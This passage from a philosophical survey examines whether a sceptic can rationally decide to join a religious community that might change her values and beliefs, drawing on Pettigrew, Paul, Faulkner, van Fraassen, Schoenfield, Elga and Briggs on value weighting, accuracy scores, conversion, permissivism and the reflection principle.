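Since the weight can decide the case, the sceptic needs some reason for choosing one. Pettigrew thinks that rationality requires very little beyond having the weights add up to 1. Even if she tries to be neutral by giving each year of her life the same weight, the result depends on which years she counts. If she counts only the present year and those to come, seven future years as a member are enough to favour joining, because her present self then has a weight of 1/8. If she also counts the past ten years, when she felt as she does now, she would have to remain a member for at least sixty-seven years.

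Many philosophers would ignore a person's past values, but Pettigrew thinks they can count, for instance when the person's present life benefits from sacrifices that an earlier self made. He also discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion but now, terrified on his deathbed, wants a priest. If only present and future values count, it seems he should call one. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. The same could be true of a sceptic who joined the community during a bad winter.

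Equal weights have a more serious problem, which Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. They can make it rational to give up one's values because other values would be easier to satisfy. Suppose an activist could make her oppressive society slightly better, and all her selves, past, present and future, would value the result at 4. Or she could do nothing and learn to like the society as it is. Her past and present selves value that outcome at 2, but her future self would value it at 12. The average for giving in is about 5.3, so under equal weights she should give in, a conclusion Pettigrew finds intolerable.

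Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, defends the less familiar view that a preference a person forms by adapting to her circumstances can be bad for her from one point in her life and good for her from another. This describes the activist's position well, but it doesn't settle which point she should choose from.

Pettigrew's suggestion draws on Derek Parfit, who thought that psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves often matter more than the fact that they are the same person. A self that shares more of the chooser's memories, beliefs and values would get more weight. Only values relevant to the decision count, so it doesn't matter if the convert's taste in music has also changed. This weighting protects the activist, and it would also protect the sceptic from abandoning her outlook too easily.

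Giving less weight to future selves whose values differ from one's own protects any current outlook, including a deluded one. A member of a deluded sect who wonders whether to leave would give little weight to the free-thinking person she might become, because that person's values would be so different from hers. The more complete the change of worldview, the less weight the future self gets. This seems reasonable as a way of being loyal to what one cares about, but it doesn't depend on which outlook is better.

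Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes a similar point about morality. Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity but expects that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to his present ones favours his present self, so the money goes to charity. Fernanda wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later, so by the same reasoning she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it reasonable to give extra weight to morally better values, and Pettigrew's model can accommodate that. But because the model can accommodate almost any weighting, Burri doubts that it offers much practical guidance.

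### Why beliefs get different treatment

Pettigrew averages values but has the chooser use only her present credences, which should take into account whatever she knows about what she will believe later. He explains this with the case of someone deciding on behalf of a group. If that person has considered the other members' credences as evidence, they can't complain when she relies on her own, because they all want the truth and her credences are her best attempt at it. They could complain if she used only her own values.

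The difference matters a great deal for worldviews. Suppose the convert values life in the community at 10 if God exists and at 0 if not, and has a credence of 0.9 that God exists. That is where her 9 comes from. On Pettigrew's method, the sceptic should take the 10 and the 0 from the convert but keep her own credence of 0.05:

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.5

Her present self values joining at 2, so joining is now worth at most 2, whatever the weight, and she should stay. If the convert would value the life at 9 even without God, for its friendships and quiet, the original figure still applies.

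So before the sceptic uses the 9, she has to know how much of it depends on the convert's beliefs. If she asked contented members how much they value their lives and put their answers straight into the calculation, she would bring in their confidence that God exists, which she doubts. Pettigrew's method prevents this by leaving all questions of fact to her present judgement, but it can't establish whether that judgement deserves so much authority.

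### Other selves or other people

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul objects in her 2022 review of Pettigrew's book that it treats a person's future selves as third parties. Pettigrew's method works much like one for combining the preferences of different citizens, but the sceptic wants to know whether to become the convert, and she can't settle that by treating the convert as another person with her own interests. The philosopher Rebecca Chan raises a related problem about faith. If conversion would replace the sceptic with a different person, at least in the sense that matters to self-interest, then the convert's happiness does the sceptic no good.

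Pettigrew accepts the comparison with a group, and in a later essay about the book he describes himself as "a corporate entity, a collective" made up of selves with different values. His weights weaken the objection somewhat, because they depend on how closely two selves are connected, and nobody else is connected to the sceptic as her own future self is. But Paul wants the sceptic to be able to see the convert's life as her own future, and giving the convert more weight doesn't help her do that. People make sacrifices for their old age without imagining it from the inside, so Paul may be asking for more than a rational choice requires.

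Paul's other objection is that the method assumes values can be compared between selves. If the sceptic writes down 2 and the convert 9, both numbers must be on the same scale, because averaging them otherwise would be like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. Setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1 doesn't solve this. Pettigrew points out that a man who imagined ever worse tortures would then count as valuing lemon ice cream more and more, only because his worst outcome was getting worse.

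His solution, already in the book, is to compare differences in value. Suppose the convert remembers that she used to value community life at 2 and life in prison at −5, a difference of 7. If she judges that her opinion of community life has since risen by the same amount, she now values it at 9. Two such judgements about different outcomes are enough to put her old and new values on the same scale.

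This is ingenious, but the convert can make the comparison only after she has changed. The sceptic has to guess what she would say, and the convert may misremember how she used to feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites research on how disabled people judge their own welfare, which suggests that such comparisons are difficult.

Even the values of one self are hard to measure. The standard method uses gambles. Suppose a person's best outcome is worth 10 and her worst is worth 0. If she is indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome is worth 7.5. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable. Climbing a mountain without any danger would be a different experience, and many mountaineers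 would value it less. Randell thinks the same holds for some other transformative choices, such as becoming a teacher when one might end up jaded. If so, the sceptic's attitude to a gamble won't show how much she values joining for certain.

R.A. Briggs, who first raised the problem of comparing values between selves, proposed an alternative in 2015. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as giving priority to the preferences a person actually has over the course of her life, rather than those she would have had if she had chosen differently. Among her actual preferences, the present ones have no special status. This fits the ordinary idea that a prudent person gives next year's toothache as much weight as today's.

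The sceptic's choice, however, determines which preferences will be actual, because they will include the convert's only if she joins. If each later self would prefer the life it has, her later preferences will support whichever option she takes, and she can't use them to decide between the two without a further rule. Briggs's view also requires comparisons between selves, since the sceptic's current preferences will conflict with those she acquires.

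### Possibilities she can't yet describe

Pettigrew's method also requires the chooser to describe the outcomes finely enough to include everything that any of his selves, past, present or possible, cares about. This is hard when a whole worldview may change. Without that detail, the result can depend on how finely he describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, a prospective parent is deciding whether to adopt a daughter, Sophie, who might turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. The parent would come to value the two possibilities differently as he learned more about her. If he lists only adopting and not adopting, adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. If he lists Sophie's possible personalities and the ways his values might develop, adopting is worth 0.

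The sceptic may not be able to do this. She can list "I feel a sense of presence" and "I feel nothing", but the members may care about distinctions she has never heard of. Decision theorists call the discovery of new possibilities "awareness growth". According to Villiger, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2022 that Paul's problem about unknown experiences is part of the more general problem of how to act rationally when one's awareness may grow. Economists and decision theorists had been discussing that problem for decades.

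Not knowing the value of an outcome is different from not having thought of it. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite can still write "I eat Vegemite" on her list and wonder how much she would like it. The sceptic can't list a possibility she lacks the concepts to describe, so she can only add an entry for "something I haven't thought of". Suppose she gives it a credence of 0.2, and the outcomes she can describe have an average value of 9. If the value of the unknown outcome is *y*, joining is worth 7.2 + 0.2*y*, which is more than 8 only if *y* is above 4. She might estimate *y* from how earlier surprises in her life turned out, though probably none was as large as this.

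New possibilities can also change what counts as evidence. The sceptic earlier estimated that a year of prayer would give her a sense of presence with a probability of 0.8 if God exists and 0.4 if not. If she felt nothing all year, her credence should therefore fall from 0.05 to:

(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.017

But suppose the members then tell her that God sends a long dryness in prayer to people who are making progress. She hadn't considered this when she made her estimates. If she accepts it, a year of feeling nothing no longer counts against God in the way she had planned.

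She should be careful, because a doctrine that predicts both a sense of presence and its absence gets little support from either. But she can't refuse to revise her estimates, since people do sometimes learn that they overlooked an explanation. One cautious rule is to lower all her old credences in the same proportion to make room for the new possibility. That works only if the new idea has no special bearing on any of the old ones, unlike, for example, a conception of God that escapes her main objection to believing in one. She can't tell whether an idea will have such a bearing before she has heard it.

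Awareness growth therefore gives her a reason to hold her present view with some modesty, since her 0.05 depends on the possibilities she can describe. It doesn't give her a reason to move towards the members' view in particular, because they may have overlooked something too. In the community, she could discover an explanation of their experiences that none of them has thought of.

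## Judging a change of standards by the old standards or the new

Suppose the sceptic joins the community after all and often feels a sense of presence while she prays. On her earlier estimates of how likely this was, 0.8 if God exists and 0.4 if not, her credence should have risen from 0.05 to about 0.095. But the year has also changed her epistemic standards. She now thinks that if there were no God, hardly anyone would feel what she has felt, and she replaces the 0.4 with 0.01. Starting from the same 0.05, she gets:

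(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.81

The change is a mistake by her old standards, because she has learned nothing new about how often people would have such experiences in a world without God. By her new standards, her earlier figure of 0.4 was the mistake. The new standards justify the change, but she accepts them only because she has already changed. Even if she had expected to end up with a credence of 0.81, and the reflection principle had required her to adopt it in advance, she would still have wanted to know whether the change was an improvement.

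### Why each side expects to be more accurate

The Brier score, first devised for weather forecasts, measures how inaccurate a credence is. It is the square of the difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

Someone who doesn't know whether the claim is true can still work out what penalty to expect. To keep the numbers symmetrical, suppose the sceptic has a credence of 0.1 that God exists and the convert has a credence of 0.9. For herself, the sceptic expects a penalty of:

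0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

For the convert, she expects:

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73

The convert does the same sums and gets the mirror image.

| Who is judging | Expected penalty for a credence of 0.1 | Expected penalty for a credence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptic (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The convert (0.9) | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Someone with a credence of *p* expects a credence of *x* to earn a penalty of:

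*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is the same for every *x*, and the second is zero only when *x* equals *p*. So each person expects her own credence to be the most accurate, and other credences to be less accurate the further they are from hers.

Each set of standards also has the lower expected penalty when judged by itself. After a year with a sense of presence, the sceptic would reach a credence of 0.095 by her old standards and 0.81 by her new ones. Judged by the old standards, the expected penalty is about 0.09 for following the old standards and about 0.59 for following the new. Judged by the new standards, it is about 0.66 for following the old and about 0.16 for following the new.

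In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis called a method of forming credences "immodest" if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He compared choosing a method to choosing among consumer magazines that rank one another as well as toasters and cars, where a reader would already need to know which magazine to consult before using its rankings to choose one.

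Lewis thought that a method had to be immodest for anyone to have stable trust in it. If a magazine advised its readers to buy a rival instead, a reader who trusted it completely would have to stop trusting it. But he thought that "immodesty is too easy to come by", and retold the story of a crystal-gazer who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether it was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

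The crystal-gazer would probably have seen "Yes" whether or not the ball was reliable, so her answer is no evidence that it is. Likewise, every credence from 0 to 1 passes the Brier calculation, so a person would get the same favourable result however wrong she was. The sceptic's 0.09 shouldn't reassure her, because the convert's score is also 0.09.

With other measures of accuracy, few methods pass, but those that do may not deserve any trust. Lewis studied a family of methods, due to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, for estimating how common a kind of thing is. The methods work by adding imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the real ones. Adding more of them makes the estimate more cautious. Using a measure of accuracy that Carnap had also used, Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. When the sample is a single white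 swan, that method adds no imaginary observations, so anyone who followed it would be certain that the next swan was white. Lewis preferred to reject the measure of accuracy.

### Conversions and revolutions

Faulkner has a theory of why argument can't take some people from one view to another. He calls a new way of thinking "prospectively unintelligible" to a person if it yields a judgement that they can neither see to be true nor reach by reasoning from within their old way of thinking. The person may fully understand the judgement. Saul, for example, could have known what the followers of Jesus claimed and taken it to be false, but he couldn't make sense of their believing it. Faulkner ties the definition to a particular person and time because someone else might reach the same judgement, or the same person might reach it later.

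Faulkner adds two other features. A change is non-voluntary if the person can't choose it, and it involves retrospective unintelligibility if the old way of thinking makes no sense from within the new one. He reserves "conversion" for changes with all three features, a much narrower meaning than the ordinary one. He calls a change a "revolution" if the new view was out of reach and the change has just one of the other two features.

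| Change | New view out of reach beforehand | Not chosen | Old view unintelligible afterwards | Faulkner's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saul becoming the apostle Paul | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conversion |
| Astronomers accepting Copernicus | Yes | Yes | No | Revolution |
| Becoming a vampire | Yes | No | Yes | Revolution |

The sceptic doesn't fit neatly into the table, because she can't choose to believe in God but can choose to spend a year in the community. Faulkner counts a change as chosen if the person can act in a way that she knows will bring it about. If nearly everyone who joins comes to believe, her change would be a revolution, and if only a few do, it would be closer to a conversion. This distinction matters for Faulkner's account of justification because he thinks people can have practical reasons for a change they can choose.

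People can also seem to agree when they are thinking in different ways. Faulkner gives an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant-colonel repeatedly lends army money to a merchant, Trifonov, who pays it back with interest. When Trifonov hears that the lieutenant-colonel is about to lose his command, he keeps the last 4,500 roubles. Faulkner imagines that the lieutenant-colonel had trusted Trifonov as a friend. Before the last loan, both men would have said that Trifonov should repay what he borrowed, but Trifonov would have meant that repaying was good for business. No argument from self-interest would have led him to see the debt as his friend did.

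### Deep disagreement

For judgements of fact, Faulkner relies on the philosopher Michael Lynch's account of deep disagreement. It has four conditions:

1. Commonality: both sides have the same goal, such as finding out whether a claim is true.
2. Competition: they accept different principles about which method is most reliable for the subject, and the methods can lead to incompatible beliefs.
3. Non-arbitration: they share no further principle that would settle the matter.
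4. Mutual circularity: each side can defend its principle only with an argument that already relies on it.

In Lynch's example, Abel believes that the Earth is 7,000 years old because he thinks the Bible is the most reliable guide to such matters. Cain relies on fossils and historical records and thinks the Earth is much older. Faulkner imagines that Abel used to think like Cain and has just been converted. Both want to know how old the Earth is, but any case Abel makes for the Bible's authority ultimately assumes that authority, so it can't persuade Cain. Cain could come to share Abel's belief only through a conversion of his own.

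Someone who cannot persuade an opponent may still be better placed to know who is right. Lynch (2009), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, allows that a person might know things by a reliable method without first showing that it is reliable. If fossils are a good guide to the past, Cain may know that the Earth is old, even if he has no argument that Abel must accept. Faulkner himself calls Abel's view "as demonstrably wrong as any view can be".

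Abel and Cain also probably share more than the third condition allows. If Abel found a rusted car in his field, he would infer from the rust that it had been there for years. He already uses physical traces to date things, so Cain could ask why he doesn't date rocks the same way. Abel might have an answer, but it would probably depend on other beliefs, such as whether God works miracles. Ranalli thinks Lynch's account is too narrow for this reason. Deep disagreements can concern basic principles about what exists or what matters, as well as about evidence.

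Faulkner applies an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams to judgements about what to do. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams calls such claims "bluff" if the person couldn't reach that conclusion by deliberating from what he already cares about. Faulkner replies that Owen could still be converted to his family's view, though this wouldn't show that they had been right.

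### Faulkner's verdict

In *The Empirical Stance* (2002), Bas van Fraassen asked whether one can rationally take seriously the idea that "things are some way I now classify as absurd". His main examples are scientific revolutions. In *Précis*, his summary of the book, he describes an asymmetry in such changes. People who accept the new theory can make sense of the old one and endorse the change, but those who still held the old theory found the new one absurd and couldn't have justified adopting it.

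Faulkner thinks this is less of a problem for science than it appears. If scientists can make sense of the old theory from within the new one, the two must share some principles. There is then a line of reasoning from the old theory to the new, even if nobody could see it at the time. Faulkner compares the change to a diagram that makes someone aware of the reasons for a mathematical result. Someone who becomes a vampire has no such line of reasoning, but can have practical reasons for the choice, such as wanting to discover a new life.

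A person who undergoes a conversion in Faulkner's strict sense can't justify it beforehand, because she doesn't yet have access to the new judgements. Nor can she justify it afterwards in terms her earlier self would accept, because the two ways of thinking have no suitable principle in common. She also has no practical reasons for choosing it, because she can't choose it. When a conversion comes as a sudden revelation, Faulkner thinks its cause is "akin to a blow to the head". The convert can defend her new beliefs only to people who already think as she does.

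Most conversions are probably slower, and Faulkner finds a limited role for reason in them. He takes two conditions from van Fraassen, that the old way of thinking is in crisis and that the person knows of an alternative. His main example is Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, whose story he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear. For a Crow warrior, courage meant acts such as planting a stick in the ground during a battle and refusing to retreat from it. After the Crow moved to a reservation, nobody could be brave in that way. Plenty Coups had dreamed of the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and he came to think that courage now meant listening and learning what the Crow had to do to keep their land. Lear says Plenty Coups acted from "radical hope", a hope for revival in a form he couldn't yet understand.

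Faulkner concludes that such a hope can justify taking part in a new way of life, for instance by performing its rites, as Pascal recommended to people who wanted to believe in God. Taking part makes a conversion possible, much as lying down in a dark room makes it possible to fall asleep. But the person does not control the last step, which Faulkner says is not a rational process.

On Faulkner's account, someone can have good reasons for exposing herself to a possible conversion, but they are not reasons to think the beliefs she would acquire are true. The sceptic may not even have these reasons. She is curious about the community, but her present outlook isn't in crisis and she doesn't need radical hope.

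Faulkner ends by suggesting that two ways of thinking can lack a common measure and still both be respectable. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which people who value companionship refuse to put a price on it but don't think it wrong to reason about money in other contexts. The suggestion works well for things people value, but less well for the existence of God, where the sceptic and the convert can't both be right.

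### More than one reasonable set of standards

The sceptic and the convert might still both be reasonable. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism, the view that there is sometimes more than one rational way to respond to the same evidence. The opposing view, uniqueness, allows only one. It implies that there is exactly one rational credence for you to have that more than three hundred elephants exist, and that you must see some exact number of ravens, perhaps 28, before you can rationally believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield finds this implausible. She also cites palaeontologists who have read the same papers and disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, though none of them seems irrational.

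The philosopher Roger White objects that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose you think the evidence permits both belief and disbelief in some claim. One pill would make you believe it and another would make you disbelieve it. If both attitudes are rational, White asks, why not take a pill at random instead of studying the evidence?

Schoenfield replies that people think that following their own epistemic standards is a good way to get to the truth. A pill that changed your belief but not your standards might give you a belief that conflicts with them. A pill that changed your standards too would avoid this conflict, but you would still refuse it, because you don't now think that the new standards would be as likely as your current ones to lead you to the truth. The reasoning is the same as in the Brier calculation. If the sceptic thought that a year in the community would change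 her standards without teaching her anything, she would have the same reason to stay at home.

Schoenfield admits that nobody can justify their standards without relying on them, and she points out that this includes people who believe in uniqueness. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, thinks her reply only moves the problem. The sceptic's belief is no longer arbitrary, because it follows from her standards, but it may be arbitrary that she has those standards rather than others. He suggests that standards can suit a person's abilities. Someone who judges character well but is bad at statistics might get to the truth more often by relying on testimony, while a friend with the opposite talents might do better with surveys. The members could say that prayer trains an ability the sceptic lacks. She would then want evidence that the ability exists, such as something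 trained people get right and others don't.

A more serious objection concerns why anyone should want to be rational. In *Immoderately rational*, Sophie Horowitz imagines a stranger offering to make your little brother epistemically rational. Suppose your credence in some claim is 0.1, and you think that 0.9 would be equally rational. If the treatment leaves your brother at 0.9, you expect his penalty for inaccuracy to be 0.73. If it left him at 0.5, you would expect a penalty of only 0.25, even if 0.5 were an irrational response to the evidence. A permissivist who cares about accuracy would then prefer an irrational brother to some rational ones.

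A permissivist can reduce the problem by allowing only a narrow range of credences, say from 0.1 to 0.2. That would be enough for most disagreements about elephants, but not for a disagreement between credences of 0.05 and 0.81. Even if both of those credences were reasonable, one would still be very inaccurate.

### Choosing a stance

Van Fraassen's answer to his own question is voluntarism. He thinks rationality is about what is permitted rather than what is required, and calls it "bridled irrationality". Lipton, in *Epistemic Options*, explains the position in terms of epistemic policies, or ways of forming beliefs. Principles of rationality rule out inconsistent beliefs but leave people free to choose among many policies. Someone who chooses badly is "unwise, but not irrational". Lipton traces the idea to William James, who pointed out that people want both to believe truths and to avoid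 errors. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors would believe nothing, and someone who cared only about truths would believe nearly everything. Evidence can't determine how to balance the two aims.

Van Fraassen prefers to speak of "stances". Kusch, in *Stances, Voluntarism, Relativism*, describes a stance as including values, emotions, policies and preferences as well as beliefs. But a policy for changing beliefs doesn't explain how anyone could rationally abandon the policy itself. Van Fraassen draws on Jean-Paul Sartre's theory of emotion to address this problem. Sartre thought that when people can't cope with a situation by acting on it, an emotion can change how they see it. For example, an angry person may come to see a theft as just. Van Fraassen thinks something similar happens in a scientific revolution, when scientists can't solve their problems within the old theory and an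 emotional change lets them take seriously an idea that had seemed absurd.

Kindi (2011), in *The Challenge of Scientific Revolutions*, objects that this explains how the change happens without showing that it is rational. Sartre himself called the behaviour that results from emotion irrational. The historical evidence is also weak. When the philosopher Ernan McMullin questioned whether van Fraassen's account fitted the facts, van Fraassen admitted that he had never asked whether the contemporaries of Copernicus or Galileo felt the despair he described. He said that, to the extent that he had depicted them that way, it was "a literary conceit".

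Van Fraassen could reply that emotion only has to make the new theory a live option, and that scientists can judge it afterwards. That is reasonable, but it leaves all the justification to the later judgement. Despair might make an absurd idea attractive both to a physicist who ends up with a better theory and to a lonely man who ends up in a deluded sect.

Chakravartty (2004) argues in *Stance relativism* that voluntarism leads to a form of relativism, although van Fraassen denies this. If consistency is the only requirement, Abel is as rational as Cain, provided his beliefs fit together. A voluntarist can still call Abel unwise and criticise the consequences of his policy. But Abel will assess those consequences by his own values and beliefs, and he may be happy with them.

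### Standards that both sides accept

The standards that survive the change offer a better basis for judging it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose work prompted much of this debate, listed five things that scientists value in a theory even during a revolution: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. As Lipton explains, these values don't determine which theory to choose. One scientist may care more about scope and another about simplicity. They may also be comparing an old theory with many successes and some stubborn failures to a largely undeveloped one with a few striking successes. Kuhn thought the resulting disagreement was useful because it leads a scientific community to spread its risk across competing theories.

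Shared standards can also lead one person to conflicting beliefs. Cabral (2026), in *The Rationality of Belonging*, describes Abelia, a well-educated and devout Christian who is neither a scientist nor a theologian. She believes scientists when they say the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and she believes her minister when he says God created the universe in seven days. In both cases she follows the same sensible rule of deferring to experts on subjects where she isn't one. When she notices the conflict, the rule doesn't resolve it, because she also has to decide which experts to trust about the age of the Earth.

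One way to decide is to compare how often each side has been right. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has made this idea the basis of an approach called meta-induction, which *In Search for Optimal Methods* describes. In its simplest version, imitate-the-best, you predict whatever the most successful available method so far predicts. This doesn't rule out unusual methods in advance, so you would follow a clairvoyant who had the best record.

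Suppose the sceptic and the members each predict whether ten patients in the community's hospice will live for another month. The members have prayed for all ten and give each a credence of 0.8, while the sceptic gives each 0.5. Five of the patients live. The members' average penalty is:

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34

The sceptic's penalty is 0.25, so imitate-the-best would use her prediction for the next patient. Ten cases are weak evidence, but both sides can understand the result and agree to collect more. This penalty depends on what happened to the patients, whereas each person calculates an expected penalty from her own credences.

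But many claims in a worldview don't yield predictions like these. The members might accept that they are bad at predicting deaths and say that this has no bearing on whether God exists. Abel could admit that geologists are good at finding oil and still deny that they know how old the rocks are. A record also takes time to build, which is a problem for disputes about events that have never happened, including some disputes over AI risk. So a predictive record can show which side to trust on the questions that both have tried to answer, but how much it bears on other questions depends on how closely they are connected to those.

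### Explaining the old view's successes

Van Fraassen tests a new theory by asking whether it can explain why the old one was so successful despite being false. Einstein's theory of relativity passes this test very well. It implies that Newton's laws are almost exactly right for objects that move much more slowly than light, and it gives the size of their error for faster ones.

A change of worldview can pass a weaker version of the test. The convert might say that medicine works because God keeps nature orderly, which explains the successes that impressed her old self. But the sceptic can also explain the convert's experiences, as the result of tiredness, music and good company. If each side can explain the other's successes, the test doesn't favour either.

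Explanations are also easy to invent. Abel could say that God created the Earth with rocks that look old. This would explain everything geologists have got right, but it would explain their results equally well if they had found the Earth to be twice or half as old. Faulkner makes a related point about the stories converts tell. The apostle Paul could describe his former self, Saul, as a blind man who had not yet seen the light. That explains Saul's beliefs as one huge error, and appeals to nothing Saul would have accepted. For Faulkner, a new view makes proper sense of an old one only if they share some norm or value.

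The test therefore works best as an addition to shared standards, and the sceptic can apply part of it before she joins. She can ask the members where her estimate of 0.4 goes wrong and how anyone could tell. They might agree to study a secular choir that keeps the same hours, eats the same food and sings the same music. If 40 per cent of the singers also reported a sense of presence, the convert would find it harder to defend her 0.01. She could reply that the singers were sensing God too, and that nobody can observe a world without God. But if the experience became more common whenever the singers slept less, whether or not they were praying, the convert would have some evidence, which the sceptic could also accept, that tiredness can produce it.

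## Deferring to the beliefs one expects to hold later

The sceptic may never get her study of the choir, but she can ask what happened to earlier guests. Suppose most of those who stayed for a year came to believe in God. She then has reason to expect that she will believe too if she stays, which might seem a reason to start believing now. People reason this way about smaller matters. If you knew that opening the curtains would convince you it was raining, you could fetch your umbrella without opening them.

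### The reflection principle

Van Fraassen turned this idea into a general requirement in *Belief and the Will* (1984). Let *P* stand for a person's present credences and *p*ₜ for the credences she will have at a later time *t*. The reflection principle requires, for any claim *A* and any number *x*:

*P*(*A* | *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

The reflection principle requires a sceptic's present credence in a claim *A*, on the supposition that her later credence in it will be *x*, to equal *x*. If she were certain that she would have a credence of 0.9 in God's existence next year, she would have to adopt that credence today.

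Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose the sceptic's credence that God exists is 0.1, and she is certain that it will be 0.9 in a year. A ticket pays $1 if God exists and nothing if not. Today she thinks 10 cents is a fair price for the ticket, so she sells one to a bookmaker for that amount. In a year she will think 90 cents is fair, so she will buy it back for 90 cents. She ends up 80 cents poorer whether or not God exists, and she could have worked this out at the start. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many take it as a sign that the credences behind it are defective.

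In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on betting arguments, because he suspected that they assume too simple a theory of decisions. He imagined a weather forecaster who announces on the evening news that the chance of rain is 50 per cent. By the forecaster's own rules, he will put the chance below 20 per cent by morning, whatever data come in overnight. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast, even if nobody bets against him.

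The principle also applies to people who don't know what they will come to believe. If a person is sure that she will have some definite credence in *A* at *t*, the rules of probability let her divide up her present credence according to what the later one might be:

*P*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*A* | *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*) × *P*(*p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*)

By the reflection principle, the first factor in each term is just *x*, so:

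*P*(*A*) = Σ *x* × *P*(*p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*)

Her present credence must therefore equal the average of the credences she might come to hold, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that tomorrow's test result will raise her credence that she is ill to 0.9, and a 70 per cent chance that it will lower it to 0.1. Her credence today should be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If she expected the result to leave her more worried on average, she should already be more worried. Joe Carlsmith has applied this reasoning to AI risk.

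The patient will automatically meet this requirement if she updates by conditionalisation, the Bayesian rule that the new credence equals the old credence conditional on the evidence learned. Problems arise when people expect their credences to change in some other way.

### Forgetting, drugs and the Sirens

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample to the rule that one should defer to the beliefs one expects to hold later. One comes from David Christensen, who imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. The rule would require someone who is certain she will take LSQ tonight to be 99 per cent confident this afternoon that she can fly.

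In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and expect to have forgotten this meal a year from now. Since you eat spaghetti one night in ten, your credence then that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. Under the reflection principle, your credence should be 0.1 now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

Ulysses ties himself to the mast because he thinks that steering towards the Sirens would wreck his ship. He also expects that once he hears them sing, he will think that the rocks promise peace and happiness. If he obeyed the reflection principle, he would think so already and leave the rope alone. (Paul has her own version of the story, about people who fear that a view will change them.)

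Van Fraassen defended the principle against all of these. He thought that after a year, a person who had forgotten the meal should have an opinion about how often she used to eat it but none about that day, so no later opinion would conflict with her present certainty. For drugs and Sirens he offered a dilemma, which he illustrated with graffiti from the Princeton philosophy department that read "materialism is due to a dietary deficiency". Suppose this is true, you are not a materialist, and your diet will have the deficiency for the next five years. He argued that you should resolve to change your mind only for good reasons. If you can keep to that, you have no grounds for expecting the diet to decide what you believe. If you can't, in five years you will have impulses outside your control rather than opinions, so the principle doesn't apply.

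A convert may argue well, answer objections and run the hospice rota, so it would be odd to deny that her opinions are her own, as one fairly could of someone talking in her sleep. Resolving to change her mind only for good reasons would not help the sceptic either, because the year may change what she counts as a good reason.

### Deferring only to a better-placed self

Most philosophers prefer to restrict the principle. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes even van Fraassen's original version as being about learning or other favourable changes. It is difficult to specify what makes a change favourable.

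Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that when you trust a weather forecaster completely, you trust both her information and her judgement. Either can be defective. If you have secretly been seeding the clouds, her 5 per cent chance of rain is too low, but you can still use her judgement by asking what she would think if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls someone you treat this way a guru, and someone whose opinion you simply adopt an expert. To treat your future self as a guru is to set your credence in *A*, supposing that your later credences will be *p*, at:

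*p*(*A* | *X*)

where *X* is whatever you know now and will have lost by then. This takes care of the spaghetti. Your future self would be sure that you had eaten it if she remembered what you can now see.

It doesn't solve the problem of the drug LSQ, which damages judgement. Elga thinks complete trust in anyone's judgement is rarely justified. If your forecaster became confident that it would rain aubergines tomorrow, for example, you would conclude she had gone mad.

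Under Briggs's restricted version of the principle, a person must obey reflection if she is certain both that she will update by conditionalisation and that the evidence she updates on will be true. Given some idealising assumptions, this version follows from the rules of probability, without a betting argument. Following it can still be uncomfortable. In one example, a scientist at a small university believes she has made a great discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her credence now if she expects to end up doubting the discovery on good evidence.

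Hardly anyone can be certain of both things, so Briggs also gives a rule for everyone else. Work out how far you expect your later credence to exceed what your evidence will then support, and subtract the difference:

*P*(*A* | *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*) = *x* − *D*

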